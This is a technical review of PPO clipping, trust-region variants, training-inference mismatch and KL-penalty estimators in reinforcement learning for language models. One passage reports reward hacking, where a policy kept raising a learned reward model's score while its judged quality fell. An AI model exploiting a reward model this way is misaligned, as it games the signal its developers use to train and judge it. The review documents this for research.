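The sampled probability ratio leaves out every action except the sampled one. Suppose the old probabilities are 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and an update swaps the last two. If the first action was sampled, its ratio is exactly 1, yet the TV is 0.38. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) proved in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* that with three or more actions, KL(old || new) can be infinite while the sampled ratio is within the clipping range. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reply in *Simple Policy Optimization* that this is an extreme case involving one data point, and that over a large batch the ratios do estimate the mean TV. Their reply is stronger for robots than for language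 models, because a batch of text usually contains only one continuation of any long prefix, so no other sample shows how the probabilities of other actions changed in that state.

Another weakness is that clipping flattens the objective without pulling a ratio back. Gradients from other samples may still move the ratio further out, because all samples share the network's parameters. For example, suppose two samples with advantage 1 depend on a single parameter θ, with ratios exp(θ) and exp(θ/4). As training raises θ from 0, the first ratio reaches the clipping limit of 1.2 at θ = 0.18 and its gradient disappears. The second sample's gradient continues to raise θ until the second ratio reaches 1.2 at θ = 0.73, when the first ratio is 2.07.

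The test also has no effect on the first gradient step after each new batch. If that step is too large, clipping begins only after the policy has left the range.

### Measurements in robot simulations

Wang and colleagues found that the largest ratios exceeded 4 in almost all of their benchmark tasks, although the intended limit was 1.2. They showed that the next gradient step moves an already clipped ratio further out when the gradient of the whole batch agrees in direction with the gradient of that sample. This condition held for 25% to 45% of a million samples, depending on the task.

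*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) measured the maximum ratio and the mean KL during training on Humanoid, a simulated walking robot. It compared TRPO, the standard implementation of PPO, and a version of PPO with clipping but none of that implementation's extra features. The maximum ratio regularly exceeded the limit in the PPO runs, while the mean KL stayed within TRPO's bound of 0.07 in all of them. The results were similar on states not used in the update.

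The measurements show that PPO did not enforce the limit in its own formula and that something else was keeping the policies close together. A developer who logged only the mean KL would have seen no problem, and there was none in terms of reward. Although both versions of PPO used the same clipped objective, KL rose throughout training in the stripped-down version but peaked halfway and then fell in the standard one.

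### Rare and common tokens in language models

A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, most of them very unlikely, so PPO's uneven treatment of rare and common tokens matters a great deal. Qi and colleagues illustrate it with two changes:

- A token rises from a probability of 0.0001 to 0.01. Its ratio is 100, so PPO clips it, although the change moves less than one percentage point of probability.
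- A token falls from 0.99 to 0.80. Its ratio is 0.808, just inside the range, so PPO allows it, although the change moves 19 points.

With ε = 0.2, PPO allows a token's probability to change by up to a fifth of its old value, which is 0.18 for a token at 0.9 and 0.00002 for a token at 0.0001.

To see which tokens this affects, Qi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems with GRPO and listed the tokens it clipped most often. Many were numbers and mathematical symbols, and others were words that organise an argument, such as "Wait", "Thus" and "Since". In a separate experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, they switched off clipping for tokens whose old probability was below 0.1, and the training reward rose substantially faster. Removing clipping for both increases and decreases in probability worked best. Removing it only for increases helped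 little, while removing it only for decreases sped up early learning, but performance later fell as the model's outputs lost variety.

DPPO keeps PPO's structure but replaces the ratio test. It sets a sample's gradient to zero if the ratio has moved in the direction the advantage favours and an estimate of the divergence exceeds a threshold. Storing probabilities for the whole vocabulary would take too much memory, so the simplest estimate uses only two outcomes, the sampled token and everything else. The estimated TV is then the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. A second estimate keeps the 20 most likely tokens separate and combines the rest.

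By the data-processing inequality, both estimates are at most the true divergence. The two-outcome version misses an exchange of probability between two unsampled tokens, just as the ratio test does. The 20-token version misses very little. In one run these tokens held 99.4% of the probability at the start and 99.9% after 100 training steps. The two versions still performed about equally well, so missing exchanges between unsampled tokens does not seem to have hurt performance much in these experiments.

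### Training runs with and without a divergence mask

Qi and colleagues tested stability on 1,460 mathematics problems that their 1.5-billion-parameter starting model could already solve at least sometimes. A model trained with a stable algorithm should eventually solve all of them. Runs without a limit on the policy collapsed, while DPPO reached nearly perfect scores.

Runs also collapsed when the limit compared the new policy to the wrong old probabilities. Many training systems generate samples with slightly different software from the software they train with, then recompute the old probabilities with the training software and use those for the limit. An otherwise stable DPPO run failed when it switched to recomputed probabilities. The limit therefore has to use the probabilities that generated the text, and skipping the recomputation also saves about a quarter of the training compute.

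To find which updates caused the instability, they took an unstable algorithm and added the smallest restriction that would stabilise it. Blocking samples with a negative advantage whose token had lost at least 0.5 in probability was enough. These made up at most 0.5% of updates. With a threshold of 0.8, the run still collapsed. This is good evidence that the collapse comes from a few extreme updates, which would barely change a mean over the batch. It is weaker evidence for preferring TV to ratios, because a token that loses at least 0.5 in probability always has a ratio of 0.5 or less, so PPO's test, applied to the same old probabilities, would have blocked these samples too.

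In five larger experiments with Qwen3 models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO improved faster than GRPO and finished with higher scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions. GRPO collapsed in one of the five. Qi and colleagues argue that DPPO did better because ratio clipping is too strict with rare tokens and too lenient with common ones.

The thresholds support only the first half of this explanation. In four of the five experiments, the TV version allowed a token's probability to change by up to 0.2. PPO's test never allows a token to fall by more than a fifth of its old probability, which is at most 0.2, so the TV version was no stricter on falls for any token. It would allow a fall from 0.99 to 0.80, for example. For increases, it was slightly stricter only for tokens between about 0.74 and 0.80. The KL version, with a threshold of 0.05, was much stricter with common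 tokens and would allow a token at 0.99 to fall only to about 0.92. Both versions beat GRPO, and both give rare tokens more freedom than it does, which is the change they share.

Qi and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model against a learned reward model. After 150 steps, DPPO reached a reward of 51.3, compared with 36.7 for GRPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where an automated judge compares responses with those of another model, the length-adjusted win rate was 80.9% for DPPO, 77.1% for GRPO and 59.4% for the starting model. DPPO's reward rose to 70.3 by step 450, but later checkpoints had lower AlpacaEval scores, which Qi and colleagues take as a sign of reward hacking. The better limit on each step made optimisation more efficient but did not stop the policy from exploiting the reward model over many steps. The penalty towards the reference model is meant to prevent that exploitation.

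### Comparing the remedies

The proposed replacements for clipping address two separate faults. Some push the probability ratio back into the range after it leaves, which clipping does not do, and others change what the algorithm measures.

Wang and colleagues add a "rollback", which makes the objective slope downwards once a ratio leaves the range, with a steepness set by α. The sample's gradient then opposes those of the other samples. In the example with two samples and one shared parameter, a rollback with α = 0.3 stops the first ratio at 1.2, compared with 2.07 under ordinary clipping.

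Xie and colleagues obtain a similar effect without a sudden change of slope. Their algorithm, SPO, maximises

rA − |A| (r − 1)² / (2ε).

For each sample, this is highest at r = 1 + ε if the advantage is positive and at r = 1 − ε if it is negative. Beyond that point, the pull back toward it grows with distance. In the two-sample example, the first ratio settles at 1.23. They report better results than PPO, particularly with large networks.

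SPO makes the problem with rare tokens worse. The average of (r − 1)² over actions from the old policy equals χ²(new || old). The token that rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 contributes 0.98 to this average, and the token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 contributes 0.036. For advantages of equal size, SPO therefore penalises the rare token's change 27 times as heavily, even though its probability moves less.

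DPPO, by contrast, measures something closer to the intended divergence, but beyond the threshold it only sets the gradient to zero, so other samples can still move the policy further past it.

DPPO's TV mask can also be described as a ratio test whose range depends on the token. Limiting the change in probability to δ is the same as limiting |r − 1| to δ divided by the old probability. With δ = 0.15, a token with an old probability of 0.5 can have a ratio from 0.7 to 1.3, and a token at 0.0001 can become about 1,500 times as likely.

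The full Truly PPO algorithm of Wang and colleagues tries to correct both faults. It computes KL(old || new) over all actions in each sampled state, and adds a penalty on this KL when it exceeds a threshold and the sample's objective has improved. They prove that a version of this objective never makes the policy worse, but that version uses the maximum KL over all states and the constant C from the original theorem, while the practical version uses neither. For language models, the practical version would also need the probabilities of the whole vocabulary at every position, which DPPO was designed to avoid.

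| Method | Quantity tested | Beyond the limit | 0.0001 to 0.01 | 0.99 to 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ε = 0.2 | Sampled ratio | No gradient | Stopped | Allowed |
| PPO with rollback, ε = 0.2 | Sampled ratio | Pull back | Reversed | Allowed |
| SPO, ε = 0.2 | Sampled ratio | Growing pull back | Reversed | Allowed |
| DPPO, TV at 0.2 | Change in sampled probability | No gradient | Allowed | Allowed |
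| DPPO, TV at 0.15 | Change in sampled probability | No gradient | Allowed | Stopped |
| DPPO, KL at 0.05 | Two-outcome KL | No gradient | Allowed | Stopped |
| Truly PPO | KL over all actions | Penalty on KL | KL at least 0.009 | KL at least 0.18 |

All of these methods test only sampled states, and on language models they test each token separately, even though small divergences add up over a long response.

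### The case that step size matters more

PPO succeeds despite these faults because the optimiser's settings keep the updates small. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by training at least 80 agents for each combination of algorithm and task. The standard implementation of PPO contains nine features that the original paper barely describes or leaves out, including a learning rate that falls during training, rescaled rewards and a cap on gradient size. The table shows average rewards.

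| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, standard implementation | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO, clipping without the extra features | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO, extra features without clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the extra features | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |

The extra features without clipping did better than clipping without the extra features on all three tasks. Adding the features to TRPO helped more than switching from TRPO to the stripped-down PPO.

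These results seem to contradict the original PPO paper, in which Schulman and colleagues compared objectives on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82, the best version with a KL penalty scored 0.74, and the version with neither scored −0.39, largely because of a very bad result on one task. But Schulman and colleagues held the other training settings fixed, while Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best settings for each algorithm. The best learning rates without clipping were 5 to 7.5 times lower than for standard PPO. The two findings are consistent if clipping is one of several ways to prevent large updates, and becomes important when the learning rate is too high for the others to prevent them.

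The version without clipping also benefited from the search, which included its choice of extra features, while PPO used the standard set. Standard PPO still did clearly better on Walker2d. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that clipping helps restrain the policy and keep training stable, even though it does not hold probability ratios within the stated range.

A low learning rate does not always keep language model training stable. The unrestricted runs of Qi and colleagues collapsed at the very low rates common in this kind of training, typically around one millionth. The gap between the sampling and training software's probabilities grew as training continued, despite the small step size. Qi and colleagues had deliberately chosen a low-precision number format that makes this gap more visible, so other systems may be more stable.

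## Why per-token limits weaken over long responses

Each token a language model writes becomes context for every later token, so small differences between two policies accumulate. Suppose two policies differ by 0.007 in total variation at every token, and we pair their random choices so that they pick the same token as often as possible. They disagree 7 times in 1,000, so the chance that they write the same 4,096-token response is less than one in a trillion. A per-token limit must be extremely small before it guarantees much about a whole response.

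### The error in the training objective

Suppose a response of T tokens earns a single reward R, between 0 and 1, at the end. Let ρₜ be the probability ratio of token t. The true change in average reward is the average, over responses from the behaviour policy, of

R × (ρ₁ρ₂…ρ_T − 1).

PPO and its relatives replace the product with a sum. Before clipping, their estimated gain is the average of

R × [(ρ₁ − 1) + (ρ₂ − 1) + … + (ρ_T − 1)].

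The error is the true change minus the estimated gain. If an update makes each of 1,000 tokens 1% more likely, the whole response becomes about 21,000 times as likely, but the per-token changes add up to only 10. Each token's probability ratio is only 1.01, which is well within PPO's clipping limit.

To bound the error, Li and colleagues split it by position. For position t, they take the expected advantage of the new policy's next token and compare its average over prefixes written by the new policy with its average over prefixes written by the behaviour policy. Let ε be the largest total variation between the two policies at any token. The expected advantage is then at most 2ε in size. The two distributions of prefixes differ by at most (t − 1)ε, because each earlier token adds at most ε. Two averages of the same function differ by at most twice its maximum size times the total variation,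 so position t contributes at most 4(t − 1)ε². Adding up all positions gives

|error| ≤ 2T(T − 1)ε² ≤ T(T − 1)δ,

where δ is the largest KL(behaviour || policy) at any token and the last step uses Pinsker's inequality. For 4,096 tokens and δ = 10⁻⁴, the bound is 4,096 × 4,095 × 10⁻⁴, or 1,677. The average reward cannot change by more than 1, so this bound rules nothing out. To bring it down to 1, δ would have to be about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

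### Tighter bounds that still exceed 1

The classical derivation is wasteful. Its limit on the difference between prefixes passes 1 after about 142 tokens, although total variation never exceeds 1. KL gives a better limit, because it adds up along the response and Pinsker's inequality then takes a square root. At the last token, prefixes can differ by at most √(4,095 × 10⁻⁴ / 2), or 0.45. Li and colleagues combine such improvements into a family of bounds:

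| Bound | Extra information | Growth with length | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | None | T² | 1,677 |
| Classical, prefix difference capped at 1 | None | T | 114 |
| Pinsker's inequality on prefixes | None | T^1.5 | 35 |
| Mixed, using KL | KL of 0.01 over the whole response | T | 8.2 |
| Mixed, using TV | TV of 0.005 per token and 0.05 over the response | T | 4.1 |

The best values, 8.2 and 4.1, still exceed 1. They also depend on the assumption that the KL over the response is about one-fortieth of the 0.41 that the per-token limit alone would allow. The best bound from the per-token limit alone is 35.

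In this example, the guarantees that Li and colleagues call "non-vacuous" do not establish any improvement. The theorem guarantees an improvement only if the estimated gain exceeds the bound. When all ratios are close to 1, the variance of the sum of (ρₜ − 1) is about twice the response's KL, which makes the variance 0.02 here. With a reward between 0 and 1, the estimated gain is at most half the standard deviation, or about 0.07.

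All the bounds in the table use the maximum over tokens, which can be large even when the average is small, as the rare-context example showed for TRPO. *Stale but Stable* (Yang, Shi et al., 2026) states a bound without the maximum, in which the true change is at least the estimated gain minus four times the expected sum of token-level total variations. This sum can be estimated from samples, but an average total variation of 0.005 per token over 4,096 tokens gives a penalty of about 82. The average would have to be below 0.00006 to bring the penalty under 1.

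### Why identical weights give different probabilities

In practice, the mismatch between sampling and training software often breaks these limits before any update. The inference engine used for sampling, such as vLLM, and the training engine add numbers in different orders, which changes the results because of rounding. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the problem to BF16, the usual 16-bit number format, in which the next number after 1 is 1.0078. The older FP16 format has eight times the precision but a smaller range. Switching to it nearly removed the mismatch and made training more stable across several algorithms and models.

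Mixture-of-experts models are more sensitive to rounding differences. At each layer, a router sends a token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts, and a tiny rounding difference can change which ones it picks. Li and colleagues describe tokens with a probability of 0.9 in one engine and 0.001 in the other. If the higher value is in the training engine, the ratio is 900. If the response also has a negative advantage, PPO keeps the full gradient, because it clips a ratio only when it has risen with a positive advantage or fallen with a negative one.

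Stale weights are a third cause. Many systems keep sampling while training continues, so responses may come from weights several updates old. Yang and colleagues compared runs that updated the sampler's weights after every training step with runs that updated them every eight steps. On the evaluation benchmark, the runs with updates every step stayed near a score of 0.30, while those with updates every eight steps peaked near 0.34 and fell to about 0.14 by step 449. In mixture-of-experts models, stale weights also change which experts are used. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, found that a single update changed about 10% of the experts used for the same response in a 48-layer Qwen3 model.

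To test whether engine mismatch alone can ruin training, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduced VeXact, a sampler whose probabilities match the training engine's exactly. The experiment took one gradient step per batch, which removed staleness. With vLLM, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model improved until step 280, after which its validation score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the model's score reached 0.534.

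In one such run, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the average mismatch was small in each batch, but the log-probabilities of the worst tokens differed by nearly 1, a factor of about 2.7 in probability. If such a token has a probability of 0.1 in the sampling engine and 0.037 in the training engine, the KL at that position is at least 0.039, almost 400 times the limit in the worked example.

Standard monitoring can also miss the mismatch when the training engine recomputes the old probabilities, because both parts of the ratio then come from that engine. In one such GRPO run, reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps while the recorded KL estimates stayed nearly flat. Using the sampler's own probabilities made the divergence visible, but reward still fell to about 0.4. The gradient improves the training engine's version of the policy, but the sampler's version does not always improve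 with it. In a separate check of the first ten steps, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the direction opposite to the sign of their advantage, compared with none when using VeXact.

### Correcting the mismatch

One remedy for routing differences is to record the experts that the sampler chose and reuse them in training. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) reports that this greatly reduces the KL between the engines. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) reports that reusing the experts also reduces the effect of stale weights, because routing stays fixed during the updates.

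Another remedy is to multiply each token's gradient by the ratio of its probabilities in the two engines. This is correct on average for the next token, but a few tokens on which the engines disagree sharply can dominate the batch. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, calculated that in a trained mixture-of-experts model, the bound on the gradient's squared error was more than twenty times higher with the exact ratio than with every weight set to 1. Most methods therefore cap the ratio at a constant. Yu and colleagues instead use a cap of 1 + λ(1 − p), where p is the token's probability in the training engine and λ is a constant. The cap is tighter for likely tokens because the same numerical disagreement changes their ratios less. This method had the highest average score on five mathematics benchmarks for each of the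 three models tested.

Per-token weights correct the next-token distribution for a given prefix, but not how often the sampler produces that prefix. The exact correction for a response is the product of all its token ratios, which is very noisy. If the log-ratios are independent with a standard deviation of 0.05, their sum over 4,096 tokens has a standard deviation of 3.2. A response whose sum is one standard deviation above average then gets about 25 times the typical weight.

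GSPO, the algorithm of Zheng and colleagues, reduces this noise by taking the geometric mean of the token ratios:

s = (ρ₁ρ₂…ρ_T)^(1/T).

GSPO clips whole responses based on s, the length-normalized likelihood ratio, with a clipping range of 0.9997 to 1.0004 in the published experiments. On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, GSPO learned faster than GRPO, even though it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. Unlike GSPO, GRPO also needed the choice of experts for each token to stay fixed during updates.

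GSPO limits the average per-token ratio across a response, so the total change it allows in the response's probability grows with length. An average ratio of 1.0004 allows the probability of a 400-token response to rise by a factor of 1.17, a 4,096-token response by 5.1 and a 16,000-token response by about 600. Changes can also cancel in the average, since a token that becomes 100 times as likely offsets one that becomes 100 times less likely. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026), which also describes GSPO's fixed range as inadequate, multiplies the ratios up to each token, limits the variance of this product and adjusts the clipping range for length.

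*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) still uses GSPO, with capped corrections for engine mismatch and no KL penalty, so neither the objective nor the clipping limits the total distance from the starting model.

### Rejecting whole responses

Trust Region Masking, the method of Li and colleagues, removes a response from the update if its divergence is too high at any token:

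1. The sampler stores its next-token distribution at every position.
2. The training engine computes its own distributions for the same text.
3. The algorithm computes KL(behaviour || policy) over the full vocabulary at each position.
4. It keeps the response only if the largest of these values is at most δ. A variant tests their average.
5. It adds up the gradients of the remaining responses and divides by the original batch size, so rejected responses contribute zero.

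Li and colleagues argue that masking single tokens cannot restore the guarantee, because it changes which gradients count but leaves the two policies as far apart as before. They acknowledge that the same is true of masking whole responses. The mask removes nothing if every reachable context satisfies the limit, and the error bound does not apply if any of them violates it.

Checking sampled responses cannot bound the maximum KL over all contexts. If all 512 independently sampled responses in a batch pass, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.6% of the behaviour policy's responses would fail, but the KL in those could be arbitrarily large. A single rejection proves that the maximum exceeds δ, so any acceptance rate below 100% shows that the limit does not hold, although Li and colleagues recommend a rate above 70% as a sign that it does.

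They also derive a guarantee that does not require the limit to hold everywhere. It subtracts three terms from the estimated gain: the rejection rate, the total variation over whole responses, and an error term for the accepted responses. At a rejection rate of 30%, the estimated gain on accepted responses would have to exceed 0.3 before counting the other terms.

The experiments support masking for removing harmful gradients. Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems, with vLLM as the sampler. PPO clipping made the mismatch worse, while masking with a limit of 0.05 on the maximum or 0.001 on the average kept training stable. Looser limits of 0.1 on the maximum and 0.002 on the average failed separately but worked together. All of these limits are far looser than the 10⁻⁴ in the worked example. With a maximum of 0.05, the mixed KL bound for 4,096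 tokens would be 183, even if the KL over the response were only 0.01.

Masking on the maximum also masks long responses more often than short ones. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of violating the limit, 96% of 400-token responses pass, compared with 66% of 4,096-token responses and 20% of 16,000-token responses. Li and colleagues propose versions that normalise for length.

### Limits that depend on position

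An early change affects more of the response than a late one. In *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show that the error bound weights the divergence at token t in proportion to T − t, the number of tokens still to come. Their algorithm, CPPO, adds two rules to DPPO's mask.

The first rule gives each token a weight that falls steadily from 1 at the start of the response to 0.8 at the end, and limits the weighted total variation to δ. With δ = 0.15, the limit on total variation itself rises from 0.15 to 0.19. The second rule sets a budget for the prefix. For the weighted divergence at token t, the limit becomes

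the smaller of δ and δ + b × (sum of earlier weights) − (sum of earlier weighted divergences),

where b is the permitted average. Suppose b is 0.015 and the first ten tokens each have a divergence of 0.02. Treating their weights as 1, the next token's limit is 0.15 + 0.15 − 0.20, or 0.10. As in DPPO, the mask blocks only updates that would move the sampled token's probability further away.

The table shows the best average score, in percent, on the 2024 to 2026 AIME competitions for four Qwen3 models. TRM stands for Trust Region Masking.

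| | 1.7B | 1.7B-Base | 8B-Base | 30B-A3B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.9 | 8.9 | 24.0 | 38.2 |
| DPPO | 28.2 | 10.9 | 28.9 | 49.2 |
| TRM, maximum | 25.2 | 9.7 | 26.7 | 20.3 |
| TRM, average | 26.9 | 11.7 | 28.0 | 49.0 |
| CPPO | 31.9 | 12.8 | 31.1 | 54.8 |

CPPO and DPPO used the same estimate of divergence and the same δ, so the comparison isolates the two added rules. Each rule also helped on its own on the 1.7B model, and randomly reassigning the weights to positions reduced the benefit. CPPO's gain over DPPO was largest on the 30B model, the only one allowed 16,000-token responses. This fits the theory, but that model was also the largest and the only mixture-of-experts model. A bias against long responses could explain the poor result for TRM with a maximum on the same model, but Mao and colleagues did not test this.

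The improvement in the guarantee is much less useful. With these settings and 4,096 tokens, the two rules reduce the error bound from about 755,000 to 94,000. For the base models, CPPO also sets each response's b from that response's divergences, within fixed limits, so a response that has drifted more can receive a larger budget.

Yang and colleagues vary the limit according to each token's mismatch instead of its position. Their method narrows PPO's clipping range for the 10% of tokens with the largest log-ratios in each batch. Models trained with this method, GSPO and recorded routing scored 35.8% on AIME 2024 when the sampler received new weights every step and 34.8% when it did so every eight steps.

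### Smooth penalties on probability changes

Yao and colleagues replace DPPO's mask, which cannot pull the policy back, with a smooth penalty in an algorithm called DRPO. For a sampled token with old probability m, ratio r and advantage A, it maximises

rA − |A| m (r − 1)² / (2δ).

This is SPO's objective with an extra factor of m and δ in place of ε. If an update would move the token's probability further from its old value, the penalty multiplies the gradient by 1 − (change in probability)/δ, so the gradient shrinks to zero as the change reaches δ and reverses beyond it. Unlike SPO's, this multiplier stays bounded for rare tokens, between 1 − 1/δ and 1 + 1/δ. This matters because 7.8% of the tokens sampled from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had a probability of 0.01 or less.

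Yao and colleagues compared the methods in six settings, including two with 8-bit numbers, which can increase engine mismatch. DRPO matched or exceeded the best accuracy of the other methods in all six, while GRPO and SPO often collapsed in the 8-bit settings. Training with no limit worked well in some settings but lost accuracy in three, falling from 0.25 to 0.17 in one. A version of DRPO that applied the penalty only outside DPPO's threshold did about as well as full DRPO, so most of the benefit seems to come from correcting large changes.

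DRPO still treats each token separately, so it does not solve the problem of length. Its experiments show that a penalty's design involves more than the choice of divergence. Penalties based directly on KL or total variation did worse than DRPO, and Yao and colleagues attribute this to the penalties' gradients. On a single sampled token, these gradients either depend on the probability ratio again or switch abruptly, even when the divergence in the objective looks reasonable.

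## The KL penalty in language-model RLHF: estimators and their gradients

PPO and its relatives limit the size of each update, while the KL penalty limits the total distance from the reference model. The intended penalty is β times KL(policy || reference) over whole responses. In practice, the code samples one or a few responses for each prompt and adds up a term for every token. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual term for token t:

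β [log policy(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − log reference(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)].

By the chain rule, these terms add up to the intended penalty on average. Other formulas have the same average but less noise. Developers can subtract any of them from the reward or add it to the loss, which training minimises. The formula and where developers apply it determine which divergence the penalty limits, and one common combination does not limit any divergence.

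### Three estimates from one sample

For a response or token y sampled from the policy, let w = reference(y) / policy(y). The three standard estimators are:

- k1 = −log w
- k2 = ½ (log w)²
- k3 = w − 1 − log w

The average of k1 is the KL by definition, but single values vary widely and can be negative. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, proposed k2, which is never negative but is biased, and then k3, which removes the bias while keeping the noise low. k3 adds w − 1 to k1. The average of w over the policy's samples is Σ policy(y) × reference(y)/policy(y) = 1, so the addition leaves the average unchanged. It also offsets part of k1's variation, because w − 1 is positive whenever k1 is negative.

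The table applies the three estimators to the earlier example with a direct answer, flattery and a request for more detail. Each entry gives the estimator's average and standard deviation when it is computed from one sampled response.

| | Rare response raised | Common responses shifted | Common response nearly removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reverse KL | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| k1 | 0.43 ± 1.28 | 0.08 ± 0.38 | 0.44 ± 0.42 |
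| k2 | 0.92 ± 1.79 | 0.07 ± 0.07 | 0.19 ± 0.66 |
| k3 | 0.43 ± 0.81 | 0.08 ± 0.10 | 0.44 ± 3.41 |

When the policy is close to the reference model, k2 is nearly correct and both k2 and k3 are much less noisy than k1. But k3 is eight times as noisy as k1 for the policy that has nearly stopped asking for more detail. A response that asks for more detail has w = 39 and gives a k3 of 34, while the other responses give 0.10 or 0. A batch of 64 responses has a 53% chance of containing no such request, in which case the average k3 is about 0.10, less than a quarter of the true KL.

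Amini and colleagues observed this problem in a GPT-2 model they had fine-tuned to write positive film reviews. They generated 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts and found an average KL of 6.76 nats. With one response per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 for k1 and 2.54 for k3 computed on whole responses. The k3 average was also too low, at 6.28, because of numerical errors in calculating w. The largest errors came from negative reviews, which the original model often wrote but the fine-tuned model almost never wrote.

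### Correct values with incorrect gradients

Training software adjusts the policy by automatic differentiation, which calculates how the loss changes with each parameter. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that differentiating an unbiased estimate of the KL does not generally give an unbiased estimate of its gradient. The parameters affect the average of an estimate k in two ways: they change its value for each response, and they change how often the policy gives that response. The full gradient includes both effects:

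∇(average of k) = average of ∇k + average of k ∇log policy(y).

Automatic differentiation treats the sampled responses as fixed, so a KL estimate k in the loss contributes only the average of ∇k. If k is in the reward instead, the algorithm treats it as a constant and multiplies it by the gradient of the log-probability, so it contributes only the average of k ∇log policy(y).

With k1 in the loss, the gradient for each sample is ∇log policy(y), since the reference model is fixed. Its average is

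Σ policy(y) ∇log policy(y) = Σ ∇policy(y) = ∇1 = 0.

When k1 is used as a loss, the penalty's expected gradient is zero at any β because the probabilities always sum to 1, so the penalty only adds noise. Putting k1 in the reward gives the correct expected gradient, because the term it omits has an expected value of zero.

The gradient of k2 is log[policy(y)/reference(y)] ∇log policy(y), which is the same term k1 contributes when it is used in the reward. When k2 is used in the loss, its gradient is therefore correct on average, even though k2 is biased as an estimate of the KL divergence.

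The gradient of k3 is (1 − w) ∇log policy(y). The 1 contributes nothing on average, and multiplying by w turns an average over the policy's samples into an average over the reference model's:

−Σ reference(y) ∇log policy(y) = ∇KL(reference || policy).

Using k3 in the loss penalises the forward KL, KL(reference || policy), although the value of k3 estimates the reverse KL. Tang and Munos, who call KL(reference || policy) the reverse KL, contrary to common usage, describe this effect as incidental. Multiplying the w − 1 term in k3 by any constant leaves the KL estimate unbiased but scales the strength of the penalty by that constant.

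The worst case is k3 in the reward. Its average gradient is that of KL(policy || reference) minus KL(reference || policy), so training favours policies with a larger forward KL, the second term. For the policy that has nearly stopped asking for detail, reverse KL is 0.44 and forward KL is 1.13, so the difference is −0.69 and the intended penalty acts as a bonus. The bonus has no upper limit, because forward KL goes to infinity as the policy's probability of a common response approaches zero.

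| | Average value | Quantity reduced by adding it to the loss | Quantity reduced by subtracting it from the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reverse KL | None | Reverse KL |
| k2 | Biased | Reverse KL | Average k2 minus reverse KL |
| k3 | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Reverse KL minus forward KL |

Using the same estimate in both places supplies both parts of the gradient. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) does this within the loss by multiplying k3 by policy(y) divided by a constant copy of itself. This factor equals 1, so it leaves the value of k3 unchanged, but its gradient supplies the missing part. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) instead combines the value of k3 with the gradient of k2.

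### How far the policies can differ

Suppose the reference model gives one response with probability 0.001. This response has a reward of 1, all others have a reward of 0, and β is 0.2. Under the intended penalty, the closed-form optimum multiplies the odds of the rewarded response by exp(1/0.2), or 148, which raises its probability to 12.9%.

For k3 in the loss, Tang and Munos give the optimum as

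optimum(y) = β reference(y) / (λ − r(y)),

where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Here λ is 1.00025, so the probability of the rewarded response is 0.2 × 0.001 / 0.00025, or 80%.

| | Reference model | Intended penalty | k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of rewarded response | 0.1% | 12.9% | 80.0% |
| Reverse KL (nats) | 0 | 0.51 | 5.03 |
| Forward KL (nats) | 0 | 0.13 | 1.60 |
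| Average reward − 0.2 × reverse KL | 0.001 | 0.028 | −0.21 |

By the intended objective, the policy trained with k3 in the loss is worse than the untrained reference model.

Forward KL weights each response by its probability under the reference model, so making a rare response common adds almost nothing to the penalty directly. The penalty rises because other responses become less likely. If the reference model gave the rewarded response once in a million samples, the optimum with k3 in the loss would give it about 80% of the time, compared with 0.015% under the intended penalty. Training might never sample such a rare response, but it would easily find one that appears once in 1,000 samples.

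A smaller β reverses the comparison. At β = 0.05, again with a reference probability of 0.001, the intended penalty leaves all the other responses a combined probability of about 2 in a million, while k3 in the loss leaves them 5%. In this example, k3 in the loss is better at preserving existing behaviour than at preventing new behaviour.

Tang and Munos confirmed the different optimum in simulations with 100 possible responses. The difference matters less when the policy stays close to the reference model, where forward and reverse KL are nearly equal. In their experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems, k3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar rewards at any given KL. Using k1 in the loss gave a higher KL for the same reward.

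To test at larger distances, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the reverse KL between them. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced this KL, while using k3 in the loss did little to reduce it.

### The effect of a token on later tokens

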